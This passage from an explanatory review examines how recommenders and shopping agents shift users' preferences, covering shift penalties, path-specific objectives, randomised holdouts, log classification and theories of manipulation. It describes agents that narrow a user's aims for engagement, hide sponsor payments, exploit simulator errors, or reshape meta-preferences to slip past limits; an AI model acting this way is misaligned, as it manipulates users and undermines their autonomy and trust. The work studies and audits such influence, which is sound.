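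Equal weights would not protect Ana in the ten-round example. Ten showings of B are worth 8.0 under her changed preferences and 5.0 under her initial ones. If the random recommender shows A and B equally often, her taste for B also grows, and the ten showings are worth about 7.1 under the resulting preferences. These three values average 6.7, which is still above the 6.0 for A, so the system would keep showing B. If the only penalty is for departing from her initial preferences, B scores $8.0 - 3.0\,\nu_1$, and the system switches to A once $\nu_1$ exceeds two thirds. Developers have to choose the penalty strength $\nu_1$, and the method includes no rule for doing so.

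In the simulation, equal weights made a large difference. The table shows average totals for recommenders trained and evaluated on the simulated users' true preferences.

| | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement under current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Same choices under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
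| Same choices under natural shifts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but from items that users would initially have given a slightly negative value. It drove users' preferences into a narrow region of the circle, and the short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users' preferences much closer to both safe shifts.

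Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which few companies would consider slight. The higher sum is weak evidence by itself, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. Users' final preferences are more informative.

In practice, developers would have to train and evaluate recommenders inside the learned user model. A penalised long-horizon recommender trained this way scored 15.52 on the true preferences, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one. The learned model estimated these scores as 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the two correctly but gave the harmful, unpenalised recommender more than twice its true score. The overestimate was smaller for the unpenalised recommender trained on the true users, at 8.91 instead of 6.33. This difference is consistent with a common problem in which a system trained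 inside a learned simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

### How well the assumptions hold up

**Researchers can't observe preferences directly.** Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can lead to identical choices, in which case no amount of data on choices can identify the right ones. They report that this caused no trouble in their experiments, and attribute this to the shape they had imposed on the network's estimates. That shape suited simulated users with preferences on a circle, but real users' preferences may not fit it. They also argue that correct predictions of behaviour would give some confidence in the model. As with any simulator, this check helps most if the logs come from many different recommenders.

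**The choice model may be wrong.** If Ana picks one coat over another 88% of the time, she may value it 0.5 more and choose consistently ($\beta = 4$), or value it 2.0 more and choose erratically ($\beta = 1$). A developer who assumes one $\beta$ when the other is correct would misjudge the strength of her preference by a factor of four. A recommender that only made her choices more consistent could also appear to have changed her taste.

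Carroll and colleagues reply that preferences cannot be inferred without some such assumption, and that earlier studies assumed far more: the complete rules of preference change. A moderately wrong choice model hardly affected their estimates, but a worse one did. They also found that wrong models predicted choices less well, which could help developers notice the error. This check would not help in the example with two coats, where both explanations fit the choices perfectly.

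Users may also resist preference shifts. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their innate preferences from changing much. A standard choice model would wrongly count this caution as dislike of the items.

**A random recommender has the biases of its catalogue.** If 70% of a shop's catalogue is fast fashion, about 70% of what a random recommender shows will be too, so the "natural" shift partly reflects what the shop decided to stock. The simulation avoided this problem because its content was spread evenly around the circle. Carroll and colleagues present random slates only as an approximation that removes the recommender's control over what people see.

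**The penalty can apply to harmless changes.** If an app introduces Ana to mending and she comes to love it, her new taste may be far from both safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues accept this for the sake of caution. Their list of safe shifts is deliberately incomplete, and a large distance should prompt a closer look, not a conclusion that the shift is harmful. This is a good answer when people use $D$ to review a finished recommender, but during training nobody checks whether a penalised shift is harmless, so the system learns to avoid introducing people to mending.

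Stricter safety criteria can favour doing nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) discusses a later proposal by Carroll and others to accept only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the user might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so the criterion would often recommend it in realistic cases. Kanwal and Tran would instead let a system improve people's well-being within limits, which they call meta-preferences, on how it may change them. One such limit caps how much conflict the system may create between a person's short-term wants and longer-term values.

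### Short-sighted training and path-specific objectives

Developers could try to remove the incentive to shift preferences instead of estimating and penalising the shifts. The simplest way is short-sighted training, which needs no model of the user. However, selection between learners can restore the incentive, and short-sighted recommenders still shift preferences as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues tried to solve the first problem by moving learners between separate groups of users, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in very simple tests but not in their news simulation.

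Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, allow the system to plan ahead but exclude the benefits of changing the user. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, and they treat users' preferences as an example. The system picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

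where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part would have developed under a default action $\bar a$. The action can still earn reward by every route that avoids the delicate part.

They illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream. A long path earns 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and earns 10. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. In the same way, a path-specific recommender would score B at 0.5 in each of the ten rounds and show A. If a friend got Ana interested in B, the recommender could show it to her.

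Farquhar and colleagues tested three ways of estimating how preferences would develop by default, using a content-recommendation simulation adapted from Krueger and colleagues. The first held preferences fixed, the second changed them by a simple rule, and the third simulated a random recommender. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions chosen without that incentive are unlikely to cause harm.

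The path-specific approach and the shift penalty can give the same score. In the ten-round example, a full-strength penalty ($\nu_1 = 1$, $\nu_2 = 0$) scores B at 8.0 − 3.0 = 5.0, as does the path-specific objective with fixed preferences. Weaker penalties give B a score between this and its score under ordinary optimisation. Neither method prevents a shift towards an item that already beats the alternative. If B started at 0.65 instead of 0.5, it would beat A from the outset, so a short-sighted system, a path-specific one and one with a full-strength penalty would all show it, and Ana's taste for B would rise to 0.9.

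The distance $D$ would still register that rise, at about 2.1 over ten rounds, which is the best reason to use it even if developers train the recommender another way. Path-specific objectives still need a user model, because ordinary experiments cannot identify the effects these objectives rely on beyond a single step. Developers have to simulate the default or make further assumptions about how people change. Short-sighted training is the only one of the three methods that a company could apply without a user model, but without one, developers get no warning of the drift that remains.

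### What an agent that writes text would require

All the recommenders in these tests selected items for simulated users. Applying the shift penalty to an agent like Ana's is still a proposal, and most parts of the method would have to change.

| Part of the method | With slates of items | With an agent that writes |
|---|---|---|
| System's action | A list from a fixed catalogue | A question, explanation, shortlist or stored note |
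| User's response | One item | A choice, a reply, a correction or silence |
| Choice model | A formula | A model of what someone with given preferences would reply to a given message |
| Safe shift | Preferences after random slates | Preferences after, for example, a fixed text with the same facts |
| Check on inferred preferences | Later choices | Later choices and an occasional values questionnaire |

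The third row is the hardest. A language model could predict replies, but that would raise all the doubts about prompted simulators, including whether the opinions they simulate change as people's do. The last row is more promising, because people can tell an agent what matters to them. Answers collected independently of the agent could show whether the inferred $u_t$ changes when people's stated values do.

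Text also affects beliefs. In the method of Carroll and colleagues, an item's features stay the same and only the user's weights change. If Ana's agent put her off a coat by calling it heavy, the model would record a change in her preferences, though only her belief about the coat had changed. Kanwal and Tran's formal sketch keeps the two apart:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t).$$

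Here $x_t$ is the state of the world, $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences and $b_t$ is their beliefs. The sketch also separates the AI's actions, $a_t$, from its designers' choices about the interaction, $m_t$, such as which options appear on a screen. This separation would help show whether a shift came from the trained model or from the design around it. Kanwal and Tran have not tested the sketch. Because $\theta_t$ and $b_t$ are both hidden, estimating them would take more varied data than estimating preferences alone.

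In a narrower version that could work sooner, the agent would choose its first question from twenty written by its developers, and would pick at random in a small share of conversations. The question would take the place of the slate, and the user's answer and purchase that of the choice. The random questions would provide a baseline and the variation that ordinary logs lack. Developers could then estimate how much asking about client meetings changes what people later choose, and penalise the agent for that effect before letting it choose its own wording.

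## Auditing a running system and putting an upper limit on its influence

Once an agent is in use, its operator can check forecasts of preference change against how customers' preferences actually change. Outsiders can also test some of the agent's behaviour without the operator's help. Test accounts and conversation logs are the easiest evidence to collect, but they only show what the agent did. Measuring its influence requires comparing people who had the agent with people who had the baseline, and the comparison must include many people to show that the influence is small.

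### Randomised holdouts

In a holdout, the operator assigns a random share of customers to a baseline and keeps them there for months. Ana's shop might give 95% of its new customers the agent and 5% the ordinary ranked pages, then send both groups the same values questionnaire at the start and after six months. The difference between the two groups' changes estimates the agent's influence relative to ranked pages. The shop has to randomize by person rather than by visit, and keep surveying customers who stop using the agent.

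If the shop starts its holdout after everyone has used the agent for a year, the experiment measures what happens when people stop using it. Any lasting change from that first year would be present in both groups, so comparing them would not reveal it. Running the experiment on new customers avoids this problem, though they may differ from existing ones.

A holdout also misses effects that reach both groups. If sellers rewrite their listings to appeal to the agent, customers on the ordinary pages will read the rewritten listings too.

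Operators who do not want to deny anyone the agent can invite a random half of customers to try it and leave it available to the rest. Suppose the invitation raises use by 30 percentage points and the invited group's average score ends up 0.06 standard deviations higher. If the invitation affects values only by getting people to use the agent, the agent's influence on those the invitation persuaded is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2 standard deviations. This design needs about eleven times as many people as a full holdout, because the effect is averaged over everyone invited.

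### Paired profiles and baseline feeds

An auditor with no access to customers can create two accounts that differ in one respect and compare the recommendations each receives. For Ana's agent, one profile might include "cares about a professional image" while the other omits it. If the first account gets far more office coats, that entry strongly affects what the agent shows.

Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, used pairs of simulated users to test how easily people can get out of a narrow feed. In each pair, one user deliberately explored unfamiliar items and the other relied on the recommender. The measure for round $t$ is

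$$\text{BEP}_t = \frac{\sum_u D_{u,t}}{\sum_u D'_{u,t}},$$

where $D_{u,t}$ is the number of item categories recommended to the exploring version of user $u$, and $D'_{u,t}$ is the number recommended to the relying version. A ratio near 1 means that exploring hardly widened the feed. Adding a little randomness to the recommendations did not help much. The two versions also differed in activity, however, which Kim and colleagues found to leak into preferences in a simulator with similar prompts. And the ratio describes exposure, so a user could see many more categories and care about the same things as before.

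Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, turned the comparison of paired inputs into a formal test. They consider rules of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$", for every pair on a list. They define "similarly" by what users do next. The algorithm complies if nobody could tell with high confidence, from any decisions a user might make after seeing one feed or the other, that the inputs differed. The audit has three steps:

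1. Run the algorithm on both inputs to get two feeds of $m$ items each.
2. Treat each feed as $m$ random draws from a distribution with $r$ unknown parameters, and estimate those parameters as $\tilde\theta$ and $\tilde\theta'$.
3. Fail the algorithm if

$$(\tilde\theta - \tilde\theta')^{\top} I(\tilde\theta)\,(\tilde\theta - \tilde\theta') \;\ge\; \frac{2}{m}\,\chi^2_r(1-\epsilon).$$

The Fisher information, $I$, measures how precisely a feed's parameters can be estimated from it. The accepted false-alarm rate is $\epsilon$, and $\chi^2_r(1-\epsilon)$ is the matching chi-squared cut-off.

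Suppose an auditor scores coats for formality, and the scores within each feed have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1$. There is one parameter, the average, so $I = 1/\sigma^2 = 1$, and with $\epsilon$ at 5% the cut-off is 3.84. If each feed has 20 coats, the algorithm fails when the two averages differ by at least

$$\sqrt{2 \times 3.84 / 20} = 0.62.$$

The auditor needs no customers, personal data or access to the algorithm's code. Cen and Shah make this possible by using the most precise unbiased estimate of $\theta$, which they interpret as the belief of the "most gullible user", who believes everything in the feed. If that user's decisions wouldn't reveal the difference, a more sceptical user's wouldn't either.

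The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The items must be independent draws from a well-behaved family of distributions, and the false-alarm rate is exact only as feeds become very long. An agent's messages are not independent, because each one responds to the last.

More importantly, passing the test does not put a limit on influence. A gap of 0.5 passes with 20 coats per feed, but with 500 the threshold falls to 0.12 and the same gap fails. Ana will see hundreds of coats over the years, so an agent could pass the short test even if its slant would be clear over that time. The threshold also rises with variety. If $\sigma$ were 2, feeds of 20 coats could differ by 1.24 on average and still pass. Cen and Shah consider this an advantage because it gives platforms a reason to show more diverse content, and they prove that under some conditions a platform can comply without any loss. But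 a platform could also add variety to pass the test without reducing the average gap.

The same approach works with a reference feed in place of the second user. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) proposes checking whether a platform's filtered feed stays close to a baseline feed that depends on the user's own choices. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) covers both comparisons, and its procedures require only running the algorithm and observing its output. For Ana, the baseline could be every coat that meets the requirements she typed, sorted by price. Comparing the agent's recommendations with this list would show how far they depart from her request, but not whether they changed what she says she values.

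### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power*, start from the people affected. They wanted a measure of a platform's power that competition authorities could use without first defining the market. Their work builds on performative prediction, a field that, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes it, studies models that influence the data they are meant to predict. For a population $U$ and a set $\mathcal{F}$ of actions open to the firm, the definition is

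$$P = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}\big(z(u), z_f(u)\big)\right].$$

Here $z(u)$ is some measured fact about person $u$ under the current system, $z_f(u)$ is what it would be if the firm took action $f$, and dist is the distance between them. The sup is the largest average effect of any action. If a shop tested three changes to its agent and they moved customers by 0.02, 0.11 and 0.05 on average, the shop's power would be at least 0.11, leaving sampling error aside, because an untested change might have moved them further.

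Any experiment therefore gives a lower bound. Another reason the bound is loose is that an experiment recovers only the difference between group averages, so movements in opposite directions can cancel. The formula avoids this by measuring each person's distance before averaging.

For recommenders, Hardt and colleagues derive a lower bound on $P$ from the effect of position. If the platform swaps the first two items for every viewer, and $\delta$ is the resulting change in the chance that a viewer consumes the item that was first, then $P \ge \delta$, provided that what one person sees doesn't affect what another consumes. Using a published study of search advertising, they estimate $\delta$ at 0.0048 clicks per impression. The second position averaged 0.0233, so moving up one place raised clicks by about 21%.

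*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this kind of power in live search. Volunteers ran a browser extension, Powermeter, that randomly rearranged Google Search and Bing results in the background to imitate updates to the ranking algorithm. The paper reports that, across tens of thousands of clicks, rearrangements such as swapping the first and third results had a significant effect. The experiment needed no cooperation from either search engine. An extension could do the same to a shopping agent's shortlist, although rewriting the agent's questions unnoticed as they arrive would be harder.

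These studies measured clicks. The definition also allows $z(u)$ to be a score on a values questionnaire, but nobody has yet used it that way. Hardt and colleagues distinguish power from harm and suggest using their measure to flag situations for investigation. A lower bound suits that purpose because it can show that a firm has at least a certain amount of power, but it can't rule out that the firm has more.

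### Classifying conversation logs

Operators already hold their users' conversations. In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product. The researchers looked for the risk that a user would form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not authentically their own, or act against their values.

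Their category of value-judgement distortion potential has four levels:

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | Users occasionally ask for its opinion on values but keep the final say |
| Moderate | Users regularly ask it to judge right and wrong, for example whether they are a good person |
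| Severe | Users systematically hand over moral judgement, for example by trusting only its ethical guidance |

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations contained a severe case. The most common severe category, potential distortion of beliefs about reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases in any of the three categories occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software development. Where value judgements were at risk, the assistant typically judged someone's character, often a partner's. Users had nearly always asked for this judgement and rarely disputed it.

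The classifier's ratings on a four-level scale were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That standard is lenient, because a classifier that labelled every severe conversation moderate would meet it. A cheaper model screened the conversations first and kept almost 90% of those with any moderate or severe sign, discarding the rest. Because severe conversations are rare, even a low error rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 50 in 100,000 conversations are severe and the classifier catches them all, but it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would then raise about 100 false flags, and two thirds of its flags would be wrong. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their rates as precise estimates.

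The category covers potential distortion, so the researchers also searched for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as regret. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgements. They don't take this as evidence that the assistant changed no one's values, and they are right not to. They analysed each conversation in isolation, so they could detect only signs that appeared before it ended. People may not notice that their values have shifted, and those who do have little reason to come back and tell the assistant.

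Better classifiers would not solve this. If Ana asks whether it is vain to want the smarter coat and the agent tells her she deserves it, the log records that she sought a value judgement and got one. It doesn't record what she valued last year, or what she would value now if she had asked a friend instead. To learn those things, researchers would need answers collected outside the conversation and a comparison group. Until then, they can use logs to decide what to investigate and to track changes over time. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, for example, moderate and severe cases became more common during 2025, though Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether new models, new users or greater openness explained the rise.

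### Auditing recommendations and the cues that sway them

Outside auditors can also pose as customers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) submitted 117 product questions that real people had typed to chatbots, three times each, to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. For the two chatbots, the study also sent every question to the developer interface (API) a fraction of a second later. This produced 1,536 responses.

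| Responses that recommended a product | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called some product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Asked the user a question | 82% | 94% | 97% |

An auditor who asked each question only once would have been misled. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the system, the three answers differed in whether they called a product the best. Auditing through the API would have been worse, because ChatGPT and its own API shared on average only 12.0% of the websites they displayed as sources for the same question, and Gemini and its API shared 14.8%. This matters to regulators because in August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which makes it subject to independent audits.

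The test accounts were logged out and had no history, so these results cannot show how an agent behaves when it has a year of memories about a user. The study also did not measure whether "my pick" persuades people more than "widely rated as the best".

The agent can itself be a target of influence. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how strongly a single sentence in a product listing sways an AI shopper. They showed models two matched products, added a cue such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of them, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. That premium is the cue's price-equivalent:

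$$\text{PE} = \inf\{\,g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\},$$

where $S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the cue when it costs a fraction $g$ more. If a model picks it 60% of the time at a 12% premium and 45% at 18%, interpolation puts the price-equivalent at 16%. The researchers put the cue on each product, and each product in first place, equally often, because the models tended to choose whichever option came first.

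Across 113,472 trials with seven models, choice rates didn't show most of the differences between cues. Six of the conditions won at least 95% of trials at equal prices, so they looked equally strong, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $100 pair of headphones, one sentence was worth $1.60 and another $21.40. Some cues carry real information (a product with 10,000 buyers may well be better), so a high price-equivalent isn't proof of bias.

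No people took part, so this is evidence only about how sellers could reach Ana through her agent. A holdout would detect any effect on her but wouldn't identify its source. Other audits can hit the same ceiling. Once nearly everyone accepts an agent's first suggestion, auditors can't use the acceptance rate to detect that the agent is becoming more persuasive.

### From an estimate to an upper limit

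Suppose Ana's shop decides in advance that an influence of up to 0.2 standard deviations on the personal-focus axis, in either direction, is tolerable. Statistics can't supply that number. It is a judgement about how much influence people should accept, and it loses its force if the shop chooses it after seeing the results. Here are three invented trials:

| People per arm | Estimated influence | 95% interval | Statistically significant? | Supports the 0.2 limit? |
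|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.15 | −0.13 to 0.43 | No | No |
| 393 | 0.05 | −0.09 to 0.19 | No | Yes |
| 3,000 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | Yes | Yes |

An upper limit on influence comes from the upper end of the interval, not from the absence of a significant effect. A company could truthfully report that the first trial found no significant effect, even though the data are compatible with an influence of 0.43, about as large as the immediate shifts in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. The third trial detected an influence but gives much better grounds for saying that the influence is small.

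An equivalence test formalises this by testing two hypotheses, that the influence is at least 0.2 and that it is at most −0.2. The test supports the limit only if both are rejected. At the usual 5% level, both are rejected when the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The second trial passes because its interval runs from −0.07 to 0.17.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ standard deviations, with a two-sided 5% test, a trial needs

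$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each arm. That is 393 for $d = 0.2$ and 99 for $d = 0.4$. Real trials need more:

| People per arm | $d = 0.2$ | $d = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect measure, nobody drops out | 393 | 99 |
| One block of the values questionnaire, reliability 0.76 | 517 | 130 |
| The same, if 39% of those enrolled answer at the end | 1,326 | 334 |

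Noise in the questionnaire spreads out the scores, which shrinks the standardised difference and raises the required $n$ by a factor of 1/0.76. The 39% is the share of enrolled people whom Shi and colleagues could analyse after a month. Enrolling more people restores precision but does not correct the bias from selective dropout. Adjusting for answers to a first questionnaire reduces the noise, and cuts $n$ by a quarter if first and last answers correlate at 0.5.

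Supporting a claim that influence is below a limit usually takes more people than detecting an effect the size of that limit. With a perfect measure and no true influence, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 needs about 429 people per arm for an 80% chance of passing. If the true influence is 0.1, it needs about 1,240 per arm.

Repeated checks make errors more likely. A shop that surveys a new sample every month and tests at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year ($1 - 0.95^{12}$), even if its agent has no influence. Dividing the 5% among the twelve checks solves this but raises the number of people needed for each check from 393 to about 690. The shop could instead use sequential methods, which widen the intervals to allow for repeated checks. Repeated checks can also falsely reassure. An agent whose influence is exactly at the limit has up to a 46% chance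 of passing at least one of twelve tests, so the shop must not single out a month in which it passed.

The average change can be within the limit even if a few people change a lot. The shop can look for such changes by comparing the extreme scores in the two arms, and by naming in advance the groups it worries about, such as recently bereaved customers. But in a trial with 393 people per arm, a group that makes up 5% of participants has only about 20 people in each arm. With so few people, the interval extends 0.62 on either side of the estimate, so no result could support a limit of 0.2 for that group unless the shop recruited more of its members.

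Finally, a limit covers only what the trial tested. If a trial compared the agent with ranked pages on the personal-focus axis, among new adult customers over six months, its limit doesn't apply to tolerance, teenagers or the second year. It also stops applying when the shop replaces the model behind the agent. The Claude logs are an extreme case. Zero findings in 1.5 million conversations would normally support an upper limit of about one in 500,000, but that limit would cover only visible signs that the classifier could catch, not changed values.

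### A monitoring procedure

The procedure below is a synthesis of these methods, and none of the studies tested the combination. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Fix the claim before launch.** The shop writes down the outcome, baseline, population, period and margin, along with what it will do if the agent fails. It deposits the document with an outside auditor.
2. **Run a holdout.** It assigns new customers at random to the agent or to ranked pages. An independent body sends both groups the values questionnaire at the start and after six months.
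3. **Sample the logs every week.** A classifier that stays the same all year rates a random sample of conversations, and people re-rate some of them, including some it did not flag. The sample has to be large. At a rate of one in 2,000, 10,000 conversations contain about five cases, too few to tell a doubling from chance, while 100,000 contain about 50.
4. **Test every update from outside.** The auditor submits paired profiles and listings with seller cues through the same interface that customers use, and repeats each request.

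Of these checks, only the holdout measures influence, so whether the agent stays should depend on the holdout's result. The holdout is slow, so the quicker logs and outside tests should be used to trigger investigations.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Flagged conversations double, or paired profiles diverge beyond a preset gap | People review the conversations within a week. If they confirm the change, the shop pauses the update and tests it in a short randomised trial |
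| The holdout interval lies within ±0.2 | The agent stays, and the limit stands until the next major update or the end of the tested period |
| The interval includes values both inside and outside ±0.2 | The shop claims no limit, enrols more people under a sequential plan and does not extend the agent to new groups |
| The whole interval lies outside ±0.2 | The shop withdraws the agent or restores a version that passed, tells the affected customers, and surveys them again to see whether the shift fades |

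The third row will probably be the most common result, because most shops will start with too few people. A company that hasn't agreed on a response in advance could easily treat that result as a pass.

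## When influence counts as manipulation

The size of a shift in customers' values does not show whether anybody did something wrong. Suppose the shop's holdout shows that its agent made customers care more about personal safety, by 0.3 standard deviations. If the shop had set its limit of 0.2 for that value too, it would withdraw the agent, even though the whole shift might come from accurate explanations of how reflective strips help drivers see a cyclist at night.

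Writers on manipulation usually look for one or more of five features: an intent or incentive to change the person, covertness, bypassing or exploiting the person's reasoning, harm, and lack of consent. Three versions of Ana's agent show how well each feature works as a test.

- **Safety.** Ana cycles home after dark. The agent accurately explains what reflective strips do, and she comes to value safety more.
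- **Sponsor.** A coat maker pays the agent's operator. The agent praises that maker's coat and does not mention the payment.
- **Engagement.** Developers trained the agent to keep conversations going. Ana used to ask it about durability, repairs, price and looks. Talk of client meetings held her attention longest, so the agent raised them more often, and after a year she hardly asks about anything else. Nobody intended this.

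| Criterion | Safety | Sponsor | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent or incentive | Perhaps an intent to inform | Both | An incentive without an intent |
| Covertness | Open | The operator hides the payment | Nobody hides anything, but Ana cannot see the pattern |
| Bypassing or exploiting reasoning | Gives her a reason | Exploits her trust in the advice | Each step may look reasonable |
| Harm | Probably none | Only if another coat was better | Depends on whether her old or new aims are the standard |
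| Lack of consent | She asked for advice | She did not agree to paid advice | She agreed to use the agent, not to the narrowing |

Intent separates the sponsor's agent from the engagement-trained one, but it is a poor test of wrongdoing. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) distinguishes recommenders that learn to influence users as a side effect of maximising clicks from ones designed to influence them. The thesis simulates recommenders built to polarise users and others built to depolarise them, without claiming that any platform does either. If intent to influence were enough for manipulation, both designs would count, and so would teaching. If intent were required, the engagement-trained agent would not count, however narrow Ana's aims became. A test based only on incentive would include that agent, but it would also include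 one that earns commission on safer coats, whose account of the strips may still be accurate, so an incentive is a good reason to examine an agent but weak proof of manipulation.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) side with those who think it need not be, because manipulation can work on people who know about it and understand how it works. The labelled book assistant fits this view, since more than half of its users still chose a sponsored book. The engagement case shows another problem with requiring covertness. If "covert" means that somebody conceals the influence, the engagement agent is not covert. If it means only that the person doesn't notice the influence, much ordinary influence is covert, possibly including the effect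 of the safety explanation.

It is more useful to ask whether Ana would accept the real cause of the agent's advice as a reason. The agent mentioned reflective strips because they make cyclists visible, which is a reason to want them. It praised the sponsored coat because of a commission, and it returned to the topic of client meetings because those conversations ran long. Neither is a reason for Ana to want anything. On this version of the reasoning criterion, mentioning the strips is acceptable and the other two actions are not, even if every sentence the agent wrote was true. Testers can approximate this criterion with the removal trials described earlier, by removing the commission and checking whether the praise disappears. The criterion is harder to apply when causes are mixed. If the coat with the strips is also the most profitable one, the trials can show how much each fact contributed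 to the advice, but not how much commercial influence is too much.

Using harm as the only criterion for manipulation gives odd results. Hiding a payment from the user would not count as manipulation if the sponsored coat was the best one, and honest advice would count if it turned out badly. In the engagement case, whether Ana is harmed also depends on which of her preferences are used. Suppose a plain, durable coat is worth 6 to her and a smart one 4 by her original aims, but 3 and 8 by her present aims. Buying the smart coat then leaves her 2 worse off by her original aims and 5 better off by her present ones.

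### The argument from meta-preferences

Consent raises a problem of its own, because people often agree to use a service without agreeing to what it does to them. Ashton and Franklin want recommenders to find out which changes people would accept. Their argument has five steps:

1. Recommenders change people's preferences, and one trained for engagement has an incentive to do so.
2. People sometimes want their preferences to change, and may welcome a change that a recommender caused.
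3. A system that prevented every change would therefore deny people changes they want, and could trap them with preferences they would rather lose.
4. Knowing what caused a change does not reveal whether the person welcomes it. For that, one has to know their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences.
5. A recommender that aims not to manipulate its users therefore has to learn their meta-preferences.

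Ashton and Franklin distinguish three things that a meta-preference can be about:

- **A present preference.** Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, which makes it a guilty pleasure.
- **A future preference.** One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. This differs from a guilty pleasure, which a person may have no wish to lose.
- **The way a preference changes.** Ana might be happy to learn about mending from an explanation but not from a campaign that a thread company paid for.

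The third step holds for only some of the methods that Ashton and Franklin criticise. A penalty for moving users away from their initial preferences discourages every change. The penalty based on natural shifts allows some changes, and path-specific objectives remove an incentive to change preferences without preventing change. All of these methods are open to a weaker criticism, that they cannot tell a welcome change, such as a new love of mending, from an unwelcome one.

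The conclusion also goes a little too far. We can object to the hidden sponsor without knowing Ana's meta-preferences, since hardly anyone wants a seller secretly paying their adviser. Her approval also isn't always enough to rule out manipulation, because she might welcome a taste she acquired from a false claim. Meta-preferences matter most when the agent's conduct doesn't settle whether it manipulated her, as with the mending, or with an agent that gradually concentrates on one of several aims Ana really had.

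### Objections and replies

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict the effect of an item could ask permission before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about content. But an agent's influence may build up over many small steps. If each of 200 messages moved Ana by 0.002 points on the personal-focus axis, the total would be 0.4, about as much as the immediate shifts in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. No single message would merit a warning, and 200 warnings would be useless. Asking permission would also require accurate forecasts of the agent's effects, which developers do not yet have.

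Asking users which kinds of influence they permit is more practical. Before first using the agent, Ana could say whether it may raise considerations she has not mentioned and whether it may try to interest her in something new. Her answers would be coarse, but they would apply to the accumulated effect of the agent's messages as well as to each message.

Eliciting meta-preferences is difficult even then. Asking about them can influence the answer, just as the question about work did. People may also be unable to judge a change they have not experienced. Ashton and Franklin mention what philosophers call transformative experiences, such as a chronic illness, which can alter even a person's meta-preferences. They suggest starting with something concrete. A recommender could tell a user it has inferred that they like 1970s musicals, show the films behind that inference, and ask whether it is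 right. If the user rejects it, the recommender could treat the viewing as an anomaly instead of a new taste. Such a question is easier to answer than an abstract one about one's ideal self, though Ana may accept an inference because the agent has already made it true.

Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that a recommender that has to respect meta-preferences could change those first, and then change preferences in ways the new meta-preferences allow. They leave open how easy this would be. Meta-preferences are more stable than preferences (passing a burger restaurant changes what people want for lunch, not whether they want to be healthy), but an agent that someone uses for years might still change them. Adding preferences about meta-preferences does not help, because an agent could shape those too.

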